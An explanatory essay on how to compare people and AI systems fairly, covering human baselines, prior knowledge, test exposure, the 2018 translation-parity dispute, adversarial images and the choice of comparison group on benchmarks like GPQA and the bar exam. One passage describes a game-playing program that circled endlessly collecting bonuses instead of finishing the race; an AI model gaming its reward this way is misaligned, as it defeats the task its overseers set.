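# How to compare people and AI systems fairly when their prior knowledge and exposure differ

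## What a claim of human-level performance says

To claim human-level performance is to say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task as well as people do. Researchers have made such claims about playing the board game Go, naming the objects in photographs, transcribing conversation and, in 2018, translating the news. Some call this "human parity". The evidence is usually two scores on the same test, one for the system and one for a group of people. How well the scores support the claim depends on who those people were, what the test contained, and how the people and the system each took it.

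Readers often infer more from the scores than this. In 2024 *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, citing a Stanford University report on reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics. The report's comparisons used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items marked in a fixed way so that different systems' scores can be compared. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. Similarly, passing the written part of a driving test does not prove that someone can drive.

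### The parts of the claim

The phrase "human-level" leaves six things unspecified: which people, which tasks, what each side knew beforehand, the test conditions, the score, and what someone infers from the score.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test as the AI system. These people may differ from the comparison group, meaning the people the claim refers to, such as "experts" or "humans". For example, the finishing times of a running club's members on one course are a baseline for a newcomer, but a poor guide to how fast humans can run. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, reviewed the studies behind several well-known claims and found basic facts missing, including how many people took the test, how the researchers recruited them and how much their results varied. One claim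 that an image classifier exceeded human performance was based on a single annotator.

The tasks on a benchmark may poorly represent the much larger class of tasks they stand in for. Mitchell recalls a system that did well at spotting skin cancer in photographs, partly by using the presence of a ruler as a cue. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. A high score on those photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work on patients in a clinic, where that cue would be missing.

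People and AI systems can differ in both prior knowledge and exposure before a test. Prior knowledge is everything general that a person or system brings to a task, from facts to expectations about how objects behave. Cowley and colleagues give the example of a driver who, while watching for pedestrians, can read the street signs and knows where people tend to cross. An algorithm that has learned only to pick out pedestrians lacks this knowledge. Exposure is earlier contact with the test itself, its answers or close copies of it. A pupil has exposure if the teacher reuses last year's test and the pupil has seen an older sister's copy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text that may include a benchmark's questions and answers, and outsiders often cannot check because developers keep the collections private.

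Conditions include the instructions, the time allowed, the tools available and how much of the material each side sees. Even small differences can affect the results. People get tired, unlike algorithms, and someone who takes a visual test at home on a small screen may miss what a larger screen would show. Cowley and colleagues build on the work of the psychologist Chaz Firestone, whose rules for fair comparison place limits on both people and machines.

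Readers also need to know whether the score is an average or a best attempt, whether it was marked against an answer key or judged by other people, and how large its margin of error is. Inferring ability from the score requires distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is what a person or system does on a test, and competence is the ability the test is meant to measure. Performance can understate or overstate competence. A fluent French speaker can fail a listening exam because the loudspeaker crackles, and a weak speaker can pass it by memorising the answers.

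### The 2018 claim of parity in translation

In March 2018, a Microsoft team reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators do. The team was more careful than most who make such claims. It released its data, warned that the result did not automatically extend to other languages or subjects, and defined human parity. Under its definition, a system has reached human parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the quality scores people give its translations and those they give human translations of the same test set.

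The test set came from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition. Bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation. They used a slider to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0. Translations the team had ordered from a commercial vendor averaged 68.5, and the difference was not statistically significant.

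The same evaluation included two other human entries. Google Translate output that people had corrected averaged 67.3, and the English translation that WMT supplied with the test set averaged 62.1. Microsoft's system scored significantly above both, so whether it was level with people or well ahead of them depended on which human translation it was compared with.

Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected the unit of text. They hired professional translators with at least three years' experience and showed them the vendor's translation and the machine's side by side. Each rater judged some single sentences and some entire articles. One set of raters saw the Chinese and chose the version that better expressed its meaning; another saw only the English and chose the better English. The judgements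 fell out like this:

| Question | Text shown | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning | Whole article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Single sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Whole article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The difference was not significant when raters judged the meaning of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result even though the raters and the method had changed. The preference for the human translation was significant in the other three rows. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator rendered the app's name throughout as "WeChat Move the Car". The system, which translated each sentence without access to the others, produced "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", an inconsistency that raters of single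 sentences could not see.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the original language of the 2,001 Chinese test sentences. Half had been written in English. WMT's organisers had translated them into Chinese so that the same set could be used in both directions, which meant Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the number of different words, as a share of all words, was 13% higher in the Chinese originals than in the translations. Toral and colleagues had five people rank the competing translations in article order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view. The human translation ranked significantly higher on sentences originally written in Chinese, while the machine ranked slightly but not significantly higher on those originally written in English.

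They then returned to Microsoft's own crowd ratings and kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translation was again significantly better, by roughly five points out of 100, although the difference fell just short of significance in a model fitted to all the ratings together. This is probably the most damaging finding for the original claim, because they changed only the selection of sentences and kept Microsoft's raters, question and unit of text.

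The evaluators' expertise also mattered. Two of the five were professional translators and three were bilingual researchers in language technology. On the scale that Toral and colleagues derived from the rankings, the professionals put the human translation at 2.25 and Microsoft's system at 1.20. The researchers put them at 1.32 and 0.94, a gap that was not significant, so their rankings alone would again have led to a finding of parity. Toral and colleagues acknowledge that two professionals and one language direction are limited evidence, and even the professionals agreed with each other only modestly.

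Toral and colleagues found wrong prepositions, missing words and mistranslations in the human translations that Microsoft had ordered. They suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had only lightly corrected machine output. If they were right, the human baseline was weaker than the word "professional" suggests. The human translations still did better than the machine's on text originally written in Chinese.

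The definition is also a problem because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and a small enough study will miss almost any difference. Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, made this point about the whole dispute and reran the evaluation with sample size in mind. Suppose that raters really favour the human version in 55% of the cases where they have a preference. With 189 such judgements, the number behind the single-sentence row on meaning in the table above, the usual test would detect that preference only about one time in four. Microsoft's headline figures rested on far more ratings, at least 1,827 per system, but these came from three passes over one sample of sentences. In each of three fresh samples, with about 600 ratings per system, the vendor's translation scored above every version of Microsoft's system,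 but never by a significant margin.

Members of both groups of critics later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that the finding of parity was due to weaknesses in the evaluation design, which the field then regarded as best practice. The result from Hassan and colleagues still stands as a narrower finding that crowd workers who rated isolated sentences, half of them already translations, did not reliably distinguish this system's translations from this vendor's. That does not establish that the system was "as good as professional translators".

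Machine translation has since improved enough to overcome much of the criticism. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used texts in their original language, whole documents and professional annotators. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, though people kept a clear lead in some, such as English into Icelandic. Professionals produced the human translations, but without the extra checking that a sworn or published translation gets.

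### What people use such claims for

The right way to fill in the parts of a claim depends on what someone means to do with it. If the question is how well the system handles a sentence, it is fair to object that the critics held a sentence-by-sentence system to a standard it was never built to meet. But a newspaper buys articles, so it needs to know how well the system handles a whole article.

A scientist may want to infer whether a system has an ability, such as working out from context which sense of a word a writer intended. Artificial conditions are then acceptable, even useful, because they isolate the ability. Prior knowledge and exposure become the main worry, since a system already exposed to the article and its translation may only be reproducing the translation from memory.

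An employer who is thinking of replacing labour has little reason to care whether a system memorised a correct translation, provided that it translates next month's articles equally well. The relevant comparison is with the people who do the job now, with their usual tools, deadlines and fees, and the realistic alternative to the machine may be a person who corrects its output. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic scorer gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3 among the competing entries, and translations that people wrote from scratch 13.3. The gap between these two entries, both labelled "human", is hard to ignore, although no human judgements yet support the ranking and the scorer may simply favour polished text.

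Average scores can mislead people who are assessing risk, because one serious error in a medical leaflet may outweigh a thousand good sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that defeat most leading systems, each with written rules for what a correct translation must get right. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, which implies that they are men, but all the leading systems shown used a feminine noun for them in Czech. The best system passed about 40% of the examples. The human translations passed about 99%, but this figure was bound to be high because contributors had to supply a translation that passed. These pass rates help locate weaknesses but don't measure typical quality. Scores also depend on what the judges know. After bilingual raters saw the rules, their scores on a sample of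 the examples rose from 81 to 91 for the human translations and fell from 77 to 68 for the best system. Other risks require comparisons with different people. Someone assessing whether a chatbot could help a novice do harm, for example, needs to know what novices can do without it.

To measure how fast the gap between people and AI systems is closing, forecasters need a test and a standard of human work that stay the same from year to year. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that in WMT's expert-annotated evaluations, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Machine translation probably did overtake the human translations around then. But the raters, guidelines and subject matter differed from year to year, so Kim and colleagues could compare only ranks within each year, not the scores themselves. The human translations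 also varied in quality, with errors in 19% to 87% of segments depending on the language pair.

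## Deciding what should be equal between people and machines

Critics of Microsoft's translation result restored the surrounding article and excluded sentences originally written in English, because both affected the judgment of whether the machine translated as well as professionals. They did not slow the machine to a translator's pace. Anyone who designs a comparison has to decide which differences to remove, which can only be allowed for, and which to keep because the test exists to measure them.

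Suppose a teacher wants to compare how well two pupils read, but one has left her glasses at home. The teacher can remove the difference by lending her a pair, or compensate for it by printing the passage in large type. The teacher leaves any difference in vocabulary alone, because vocabulary is part of reading. But if the teacher wants to know whether each pupil can read the road signs on the way home today, the comparison should also include the effect of the missing glasses.

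### Lessons from infants and apes

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced this problem. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines should borrow these psychologists' methods, starting with the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for language.

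Babies drop their toys, perhaps because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or perhaps because they have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Removing the need for hand control revealed knowledge that the babies' ordinary behaviour had hidden. Auxiliary demands of this kind also complicate tests of AI models.

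The same method can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Signing had removed the most obvious obstacle, so it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

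### Three rules and the cases behind them

Firestone draws three rules from research on image recognition: machines should be tested under human limits, people should be tested under machine limits, and each side should get its own version of the task where identical conditions would mislead. An experiment doesn't have to follow all three, but a researcher who wants to call a difference between people and machines deep should test for such limits or explain why they don't matter.

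The case for putting human limits on machines comes from adversarial images, which are pictures altered so that a neural network mislabels them. (A neural network is software that learns from examples by adjusting the links between many simple units.) An alteration too faint for a person to notice can change a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". But the network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person receives only the detail that the screen can display and the eye can detect. What looks like a profound difference in how they see may therefore reflect this difference in input.

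Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, put a model of the retina in front of ten networks, so that each picture became blurrier towards its edges. They then computed alterations that still misled the networks. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than on control pictures with the same alteration added upside down, so poor picture quality cannot be the whole explanation. In some trials neither answer was right, as when an aeroplane altered towards "dog" appeared in a session about cats and dogs. In these trials, people chose the answer the alteration favoured more often than chance.

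Firestone gives much of the credit to the retina model, but there is little evidence for that. Elsayed and colleagues tried leaving it out on only one picture, of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. They had also made the alterations large enough to see, aimed them at ten networks at once and limited people's viewing time. People with unlimited time generally saw the pictures correctly. People and networks do seem to share some sensitivities under these conditions, but it is unclear which conditions mattered. A follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), found that subtle alterations also influence people.

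Networks also give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless to people. For example, a person might describe one pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, while a network labels it "crossword puzzle". The person can use any words, but the network is limited to a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, restricted people to the network's labels too. They showed 200 people 48 of these patterns, each with the network's label and a label drawn at random from the other patterns, and asked which one the network had given. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

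People might have done this by colour alone, choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob. Zhou and Firestone therefore offered another group the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first choice for 71% of the patterns. When a further group saw all 48 labels at once, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Results were similar when the question was simply "What is this?" with the same 48 options. Part of the apparent gap between people and networks therefore arose because they had been given different sets of answers to choose from.

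Equal conditions are sometimes unfair. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because the same reward would not motivate all three. In vision, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest recognisable crop and a slightly smaller one, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average. For computer systems shown the same crops, the drop was only 0.14. Ullman's team concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the systems lack.

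But the team had selected those crops by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search with a network instead. Starting from the whole picture, they repeatedly cropped it or lowered its resolution, each time keeping the version the network recognised best, until the network's probability for the right answer fell below one half. The drop at that point averaged 0.99. The human and machine figures measure slightly different things, since the first is a share of people and the second is one network's probability. Even so, the result refutes the claim that only people show a sudden collapse, although people and the network still depended on different crops.

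### A gap that the three rules did not explain

Firestone also gives a case in which the gap remained. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine small networks on 23 visual puzzles. The networks did consistently worse on puzzles about whether shapes were the same than on puzzles about a spatial rule, such as whether the largest of three shapes lay between the other two. In the hardest puzzle, one shape was the mirror image of the other. People in an earlier study had needed about six examples to find the rule, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

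Ricci and colleagues made one set of pictures that they could use for either kind of question, to check that the pictures themselves were not to blame. Their networks quickly learned to tell whether two patterns lay side by side or one above the other. But when the networks had to judge whether the patterns matched, more than half of the training runs never got above chance on pictures more than 60 pixels across.

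Firestone argued that none of the three rules explains this result away. People did better than the networks, so adding human limits to the networks would hardly narrow the gap, and Ricci and colleagues had ruled out a loss of fine detail as the cause. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The task didn't obviously favour people either, since even ducklings can learn the relation. Firestone took this as good evidence of a deep difference between people and the networks tested, but accepted that another test might overturn that conclusion.

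The people and the networks also differed in prior experience, which the three rules do not cover. The people had been looking at things all their lives, while the networks had started from nothing. Funke and colleagues took a larger network that had already learned to label everyday photographs and trained it on the puzzles with 28,000 pictures. It reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles. Because they had changed both the network's size and its experience, we cannot tell from this result alone which mattered.

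In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared networks of the same design with and without pretraining, which is training on a large general collection before the task itself. Without pretraining, even large networks did no better than chance at judging whether two squiggles were the same. The best pretrained network learned from 6,400 pictures of squiggles and then averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, none of which had been in its same/different training. However, one of five repeat runs did much worse, and the same kind of network trained on photographs scored 50% on squiggles, which is chance.

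The original failure therefore reflected a lack of experience more than a flaw in this whole family of networks. People may still learn more efficiently, since six examples is far fewer than 6,400. But Funke and colleagues consider even that comparison unfair, because a person who needs six examples already has a lifetime of visual experience.

Newer models that take both pictures and text have moved closer to people on a related task. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models match pictures by the objects in them or by the relation between the objects. Larger and more capable models relied more on the relation, much as children do as they get older. Models also relied more on the relation when scenes had more objects or the drawings were cleaner, which suggests that the test materials still account for part of the failure to match by relation.

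### An inflated picture of people

Sceptics about AI can also make unfair comparisons. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that they often score machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Some experimenters made a similar mistake in earlier animal research. They tested children on a familiar carer's lap and chimpanzees behind a plastic screen with strangers, then attributed the difference in scores to species.

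Buckner challenges the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we usually undercount human experience. He would count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one. Researchers estimate that human vision takes in ten to twelve images a second, which gives 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep.

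This count is generous, because thousands of views of one toy carry much less information than photographs of thousands of toys. Buckner also admits that it is hard to say which features of human learning belong in the count. The argument undermines any confident ratio between the examples people and networks need, such as one to a million, but it does not establish that they learn equally efficiently.

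Buckner is more persuasive about behaviour that looks stupid in a machine and normal in a person. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect bonuses without finishing the race. Critics took this as evidence that it did not understand the task. But human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earns a few experience points, and observers blame the game's design. A fair comparison needs measurements of how people behave under the same incentives, rather than assumptions about how a sensible person would behave.

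### When to stop making allowances

The main objection is that people can explain away any failure by making enough allowances. A network's defender can blame the size of the pictures, then the answer format, then the amount of training, and never accept any result as evidence against the network. Buckner sees a related danger in the idea of competence, because each side can define it to suit its interests and present a disagreement about values as one about evidence. Critics do this when they demand "real" learning and raise the standard each time a system meets it.

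In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed earlier data on how far people agree with networks about seemingly meaningless images, and ran five experiments of their own. They found much weaker and more variable agreement than earlier work had reported. The agreement they did find depended on which images the experimenter chose and how the experiment was set up, and they found none for some well-known ways of making the images. A short list of labels may therefore remove an unfair obstacle or produce agreement that would not otherwise exist.

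Researchers should accept an allowance only if it leads to a prediction that could fail. Before the test, they should name the obstacle and predict how removing it would change the gap. If babies' hands were the obstacle, they should do better in a test that needs only their eyes, and they did. Nim should have mastered grammar in sign language if his vocal tract was the obstacle, but he didn't. The test also needs a control to show that the allowance has not supplied the answer. Elsayed and colleagues used upside-down alterations for this, and Zhou and Firestone used the network's second-choice labels, a less complete control.

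Successes need the same scrutiny. Funke and colleagues trained a pretrained network to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. When the researchers changed the colour of the lines, the network fell almost to chance, while people scored 91% on white lines instead of black, so the network's high score did not show that it had learned what "closed" means. A second network, which could use only small patches of each drawing and so could not trace the outline, still reached nearly 90%, largely because short line ends showed that many of the outlines were open.

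These cases suggest a reasonable point at which to stop attributing a gap to obstacles in the test. If the gap persists on new items that neither side's supporters picked, after the obstacles named in advance are removed, the defender should accept that the difference is real, but only for the systems tested. Small networks without pretraining did fail to judge whether things were the same or different, but it was a mistake to treat their failure as a limit on neural networks in general.

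### What pretraining corresponds to

Since pretraining closed much of that gap, researchers who want a fair comparison have to decide what the human equivalent of pretraining is. One answer is a lifetime's experience. Funke and colleagues describe human vision as naturally pretrained, and Buckner points out that people can learn a new handwritten character from one example only after long practice with other characters. Buckner adds that the genome probably has room only for general wiring principles, so detailed knowledge of this kind must come from experience.

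Other evidence suggests that some prior knowledge comes from evolution. Ricci and colleagues cite an experiment in which newborn ducklings learned the idea of sameness from a single example. A newborn has had almost no time to learn to see, so it must inherit much of what makes this learning possible. Natural selection also shaped the senses, bodies and rewards that guide an animal's later learning. A network without pretraining lacks both this inheritance and a lifetime of experience.

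I think neither answer works as a general rule.

Pretraining gives a model both some of what people inherit and some of what they learn from experience, but its content differs from both. Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, note that children meet cats as solid, moving things they can interact with, while a network may get only flat pictures. A language model, however, is pretrained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, possibly including the test questions.

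Bier and colleagues propose ranking several rules by difficulty for people and for machines, then looking for pairs of rules whose order reverses between the two. This avoids comparing how fast each side learns a rule, so it works even when one side needs tens of examples and the other millions. Prior knowledge can still affect the ranking. More than 95% of their participants could work out that one group of drawings showed triangles and the other circles, but only 36% spotted that the shapes in one group narrowed in the middle. The researchers attribute the difference largely to categories, such as "triangle", that people had learned beforehand.

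Researchers can't erase a person's past experience, but they can vary a network's prior training, as Tartaglini and colleagues did, and report how much the result changes. They can also use tasks that require little prior knowledge from people or networks. How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the comparison.

### Matching the comparison to its purpose

The results for the network that judged closed outlines support different conclusions depending on the question. The scores of 99.95% for the network and 88% for people reveal little about learning ability, because the network had trained on more than a million labelled photographs before it saw any of the drawings, and the people had a lifetime of seeing. They do show that the network is better at the task now, but only on drawings like those in the test. An employer with many such drawings to sort could reasonably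 use the network, whatever its method, if training and checking it cost less than paying people. For someone assessing risk, the collapse in performance after a change of line colour matters more than the average score. It would matter just as much if the cause were superficial, because an altered road sign that misleads a car is dangerous whether the fault lies in the camera or the software.

| Purpose | Hold equal | Leave unequal | Limits to impose |
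|---|---|---|---|
| Learning ability | Relevant prior knowledge, as nearly as possible; new examples and feedback | Speed of improvement; success on new kinds of material | Human limits on machines, or machine limits on people, where a named obstacle may hide learning |
| Present skill | Test content, scoring and lack of exposure to the test | Prior knowledge, however each side acquired it | Only those that remove obstacles unrelated to the skill |
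| Labour replacement | The job, the required quality and the full accounting of costs | Usual tools, speed, memory and working methods | Only those that the job itself imposes |
| Risk | The situation, including rare and hostile conditions, and the harm that counts | Every weakness or advantage that would exist in real use | Only those that real use imposes |

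## Choosing which people to compare with

An AI system's score on the same test under the same conditions can look superhuman beside one group of people and mediocre beside another. Similarly, a keen amateur chess player may beat everyone in the family and then lose every game at the local club, without having played any worse.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test with subjects from the humanities to medicine. Crowdworkers without specialist training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the paper estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.0%, according to the company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). That score is more than 50 points above the crowdworkers' and slightly below the expert estimate.

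The test's creators estimated the expert figure rather than measuring it in an actual group. They used the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile in the real exams that supplied the questions, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where they had no such score. A doctor who does that well in medicine would not do as well in law and physics, so "expert-level" here means something like the performance of a team with a different specialist for each subject.

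### From the public to the world champion

A sample of the general public can show how a system compares with people at large, and it works best for abilities that nearly everyone uses. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a test of questions that tend to trick careless readers. Most of the public can only guess at questions about organic chemistry, so a model that beats them may still know very little chemistry. The sample's age range also matters, and some researchers choose children to study learning.

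Crowdworkers often stand in for the public because they are quick and cheap to hire. But they are not a random sample, and their scores depend on how well researchers train and check them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that models had overtaken people at understanding language. One benchmark it covered was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. For six of the tasks, SuperGLUE's creators gave crowdworkers 30 practice examples per task, then had five workers answer each of 100 test questions and scored the majority answer.

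A human baseline based on the majority vote of several workers measures the group's accuracy, which can be higher than a typical worker's. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of five will then be right about 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% would do better than the typical worker but worse than the group, so readers can't tell which comparison was made if a report refers only to "human performance".

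Students are easy for university researchers to recruit, and school exams and contests supply thousands of existing scores. But some groups of students are much harder to outperform than readers might expect. In 2024, OpenAI gave its model o1 further training in programming. The resulting model did better than 93% of competitors in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where anyone can compete. It reached only the 49th percentile at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best secondary-school programmers. The contests also had different problems and different limits on submissions, so the difference in competitors explains only part of the gap.

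Low percentiles can mislead in the same way. GPT-4o reached only the 11th percentile on Codeforces, but that percentile compares it with people who enter programming contests, and most of the public cannot program.

The best people in the world at a task are the right comparison for a claim that a system exceeds all human ability, which is why AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol was impressive. But comparing a system with a champion is a poor way to judge whether it could do an ordinary job, since most jobs don't require that much skill.

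Finding the best people by testing a sample is also hard. If test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top scorer among 100 people will get about 138 on average, and the top scorer among 1,000 people about 149. A system that scores 143 would probably beat everyone in the smaller sample and lose to someone in the larger one, even though both samples come from the same population. Epoch AI suggests avoiding this difficulty by using mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. A correct solution goes beyond what people have achieved, though it doesn't prove that they couldn't have found it with more effort.

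### Specialists and GPQA

Specialists are the natural comparison for claims about professional or scientific skill, but someone has to decide who counts as a specialist. A qualification shows knowledge of a subject but not of a particular workplace. This is a limitation of using contractors, as the research group METR does for its timed software tasks.

GPQA, a benchmark released in 2023, shows how much the definition of "expert" matters. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Experts, defined as people who held a PhD in the question's field or were studying for one, scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of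 more than half an hour per question.

The non-experts tested on GPQA had far more academic training than most people. They were PhD candidates in other fields, according to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a speaker gives the example of physicists struggling with the chemistry questions. The same person could therefore be an expert on one question and a non-expert on another. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark appeared, scored 39%, which was slightly higher than scientists scored outside their fields and much lower than they scored within them.

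The experts' 65% also needs careful interpretation, because some of the questions were probably faulty. In about a quarter of the cases where experts disagreed with the official answer, they later recognised that they had made a clear mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. This is a better estimate of the share of questions whose answers specialists accept, but quoting it as expert performance gives people credit for answers they got wrong, and models get no such credit.

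Most reports now use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. The benchmark's creators kept questions that the specialists had generally answered correctly and most non-specialists had answered wrongly. The original participants' scores on the subset are therefore almost useless as a human baseline, because the selection guarantees that specialists score high and non-specialists score low. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* instead shows models' scores on the subset beside the specialists' 65% and the non-specialists' 34% on the wider collection, so it compares people and models on different sets of questions.

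OpenAI handled this better in 2024 by recruiting new people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, while o1 scored 77.3%. OpenAI said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. o1 also did much better in physics (93%) than in chemistry (65%), so we can't tell from the experts' overall score whether it beat the chemists.

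By late 2026 the lead was much larger. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the top scores are so close together. Models now do better than any of the human groups tested, so comparing them with a different one of those groups would not reverse the verdict. The test still covers only multiple-choice questions with agreed answers, which are a small part of a scientist's work. If a few faulty questions remain, further gains near the top may come from predicting the question writers' mistakes.

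### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

A percentile depends on the comparison group. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked which test takers GPT-4 had been compared with.

The bar exam's administrators publish no official percentiles. Martínez found that GPT-4's score of 298 was close to the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeaters tend to score lower. On a chart for a July exam, the same score was at about the 68th percentile. Even in July, roughly 23% of test takers nationally are repeaters.

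In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez argues for comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who pass if the claim is about lawyers. No chart existed for either group. Martínez therefore assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated its centre and spread from published averages, score distributions and pass rates. The percentiles came out as follows:

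| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, mostly repeaters | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers, some of them repeaters | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last step is simple arithmetic. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, and Martínez's assumptions imply that about 30 of every 100 first-time takers fall below it. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, including those 30. It therefore beat 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46%. (Martínez's summary gives the 48th percentile for this group, but the detailed results give the 45th, which fits the arithmetic better.)

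VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers behind the original result reject Martínez's conclusion. The exact percentiles for the last two groups depend on the assumed bell curve. But the drop in GPT-4's rank is hard to dispute, because removing people who score below it can only lower its rank. The drop on the written part seems most relevant to legal work, since lawyers write documents and rarely answer multiple-choice questions.

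Those who pass are still an imperfect proxy for lawyers. They have just spent months revising, and a lawyer with ten years' experience might do worse on the same exam. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. Provided the essay marks were sound, the finding that GPT-4 passed is more secure than any of the percentiles, because 270 is a fixed standard that doesn't depend on who else takes the exam.

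### A profile against educated adults

Both cases used people who happened to be available. A Google DeepMind team has proposed choosing one group in advance and using it for a wide range of abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want to track how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which loosely means AI with the full breadth of human cognitive ability. They divide that ability into ten faculties:

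- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

The last two combine several of the others.

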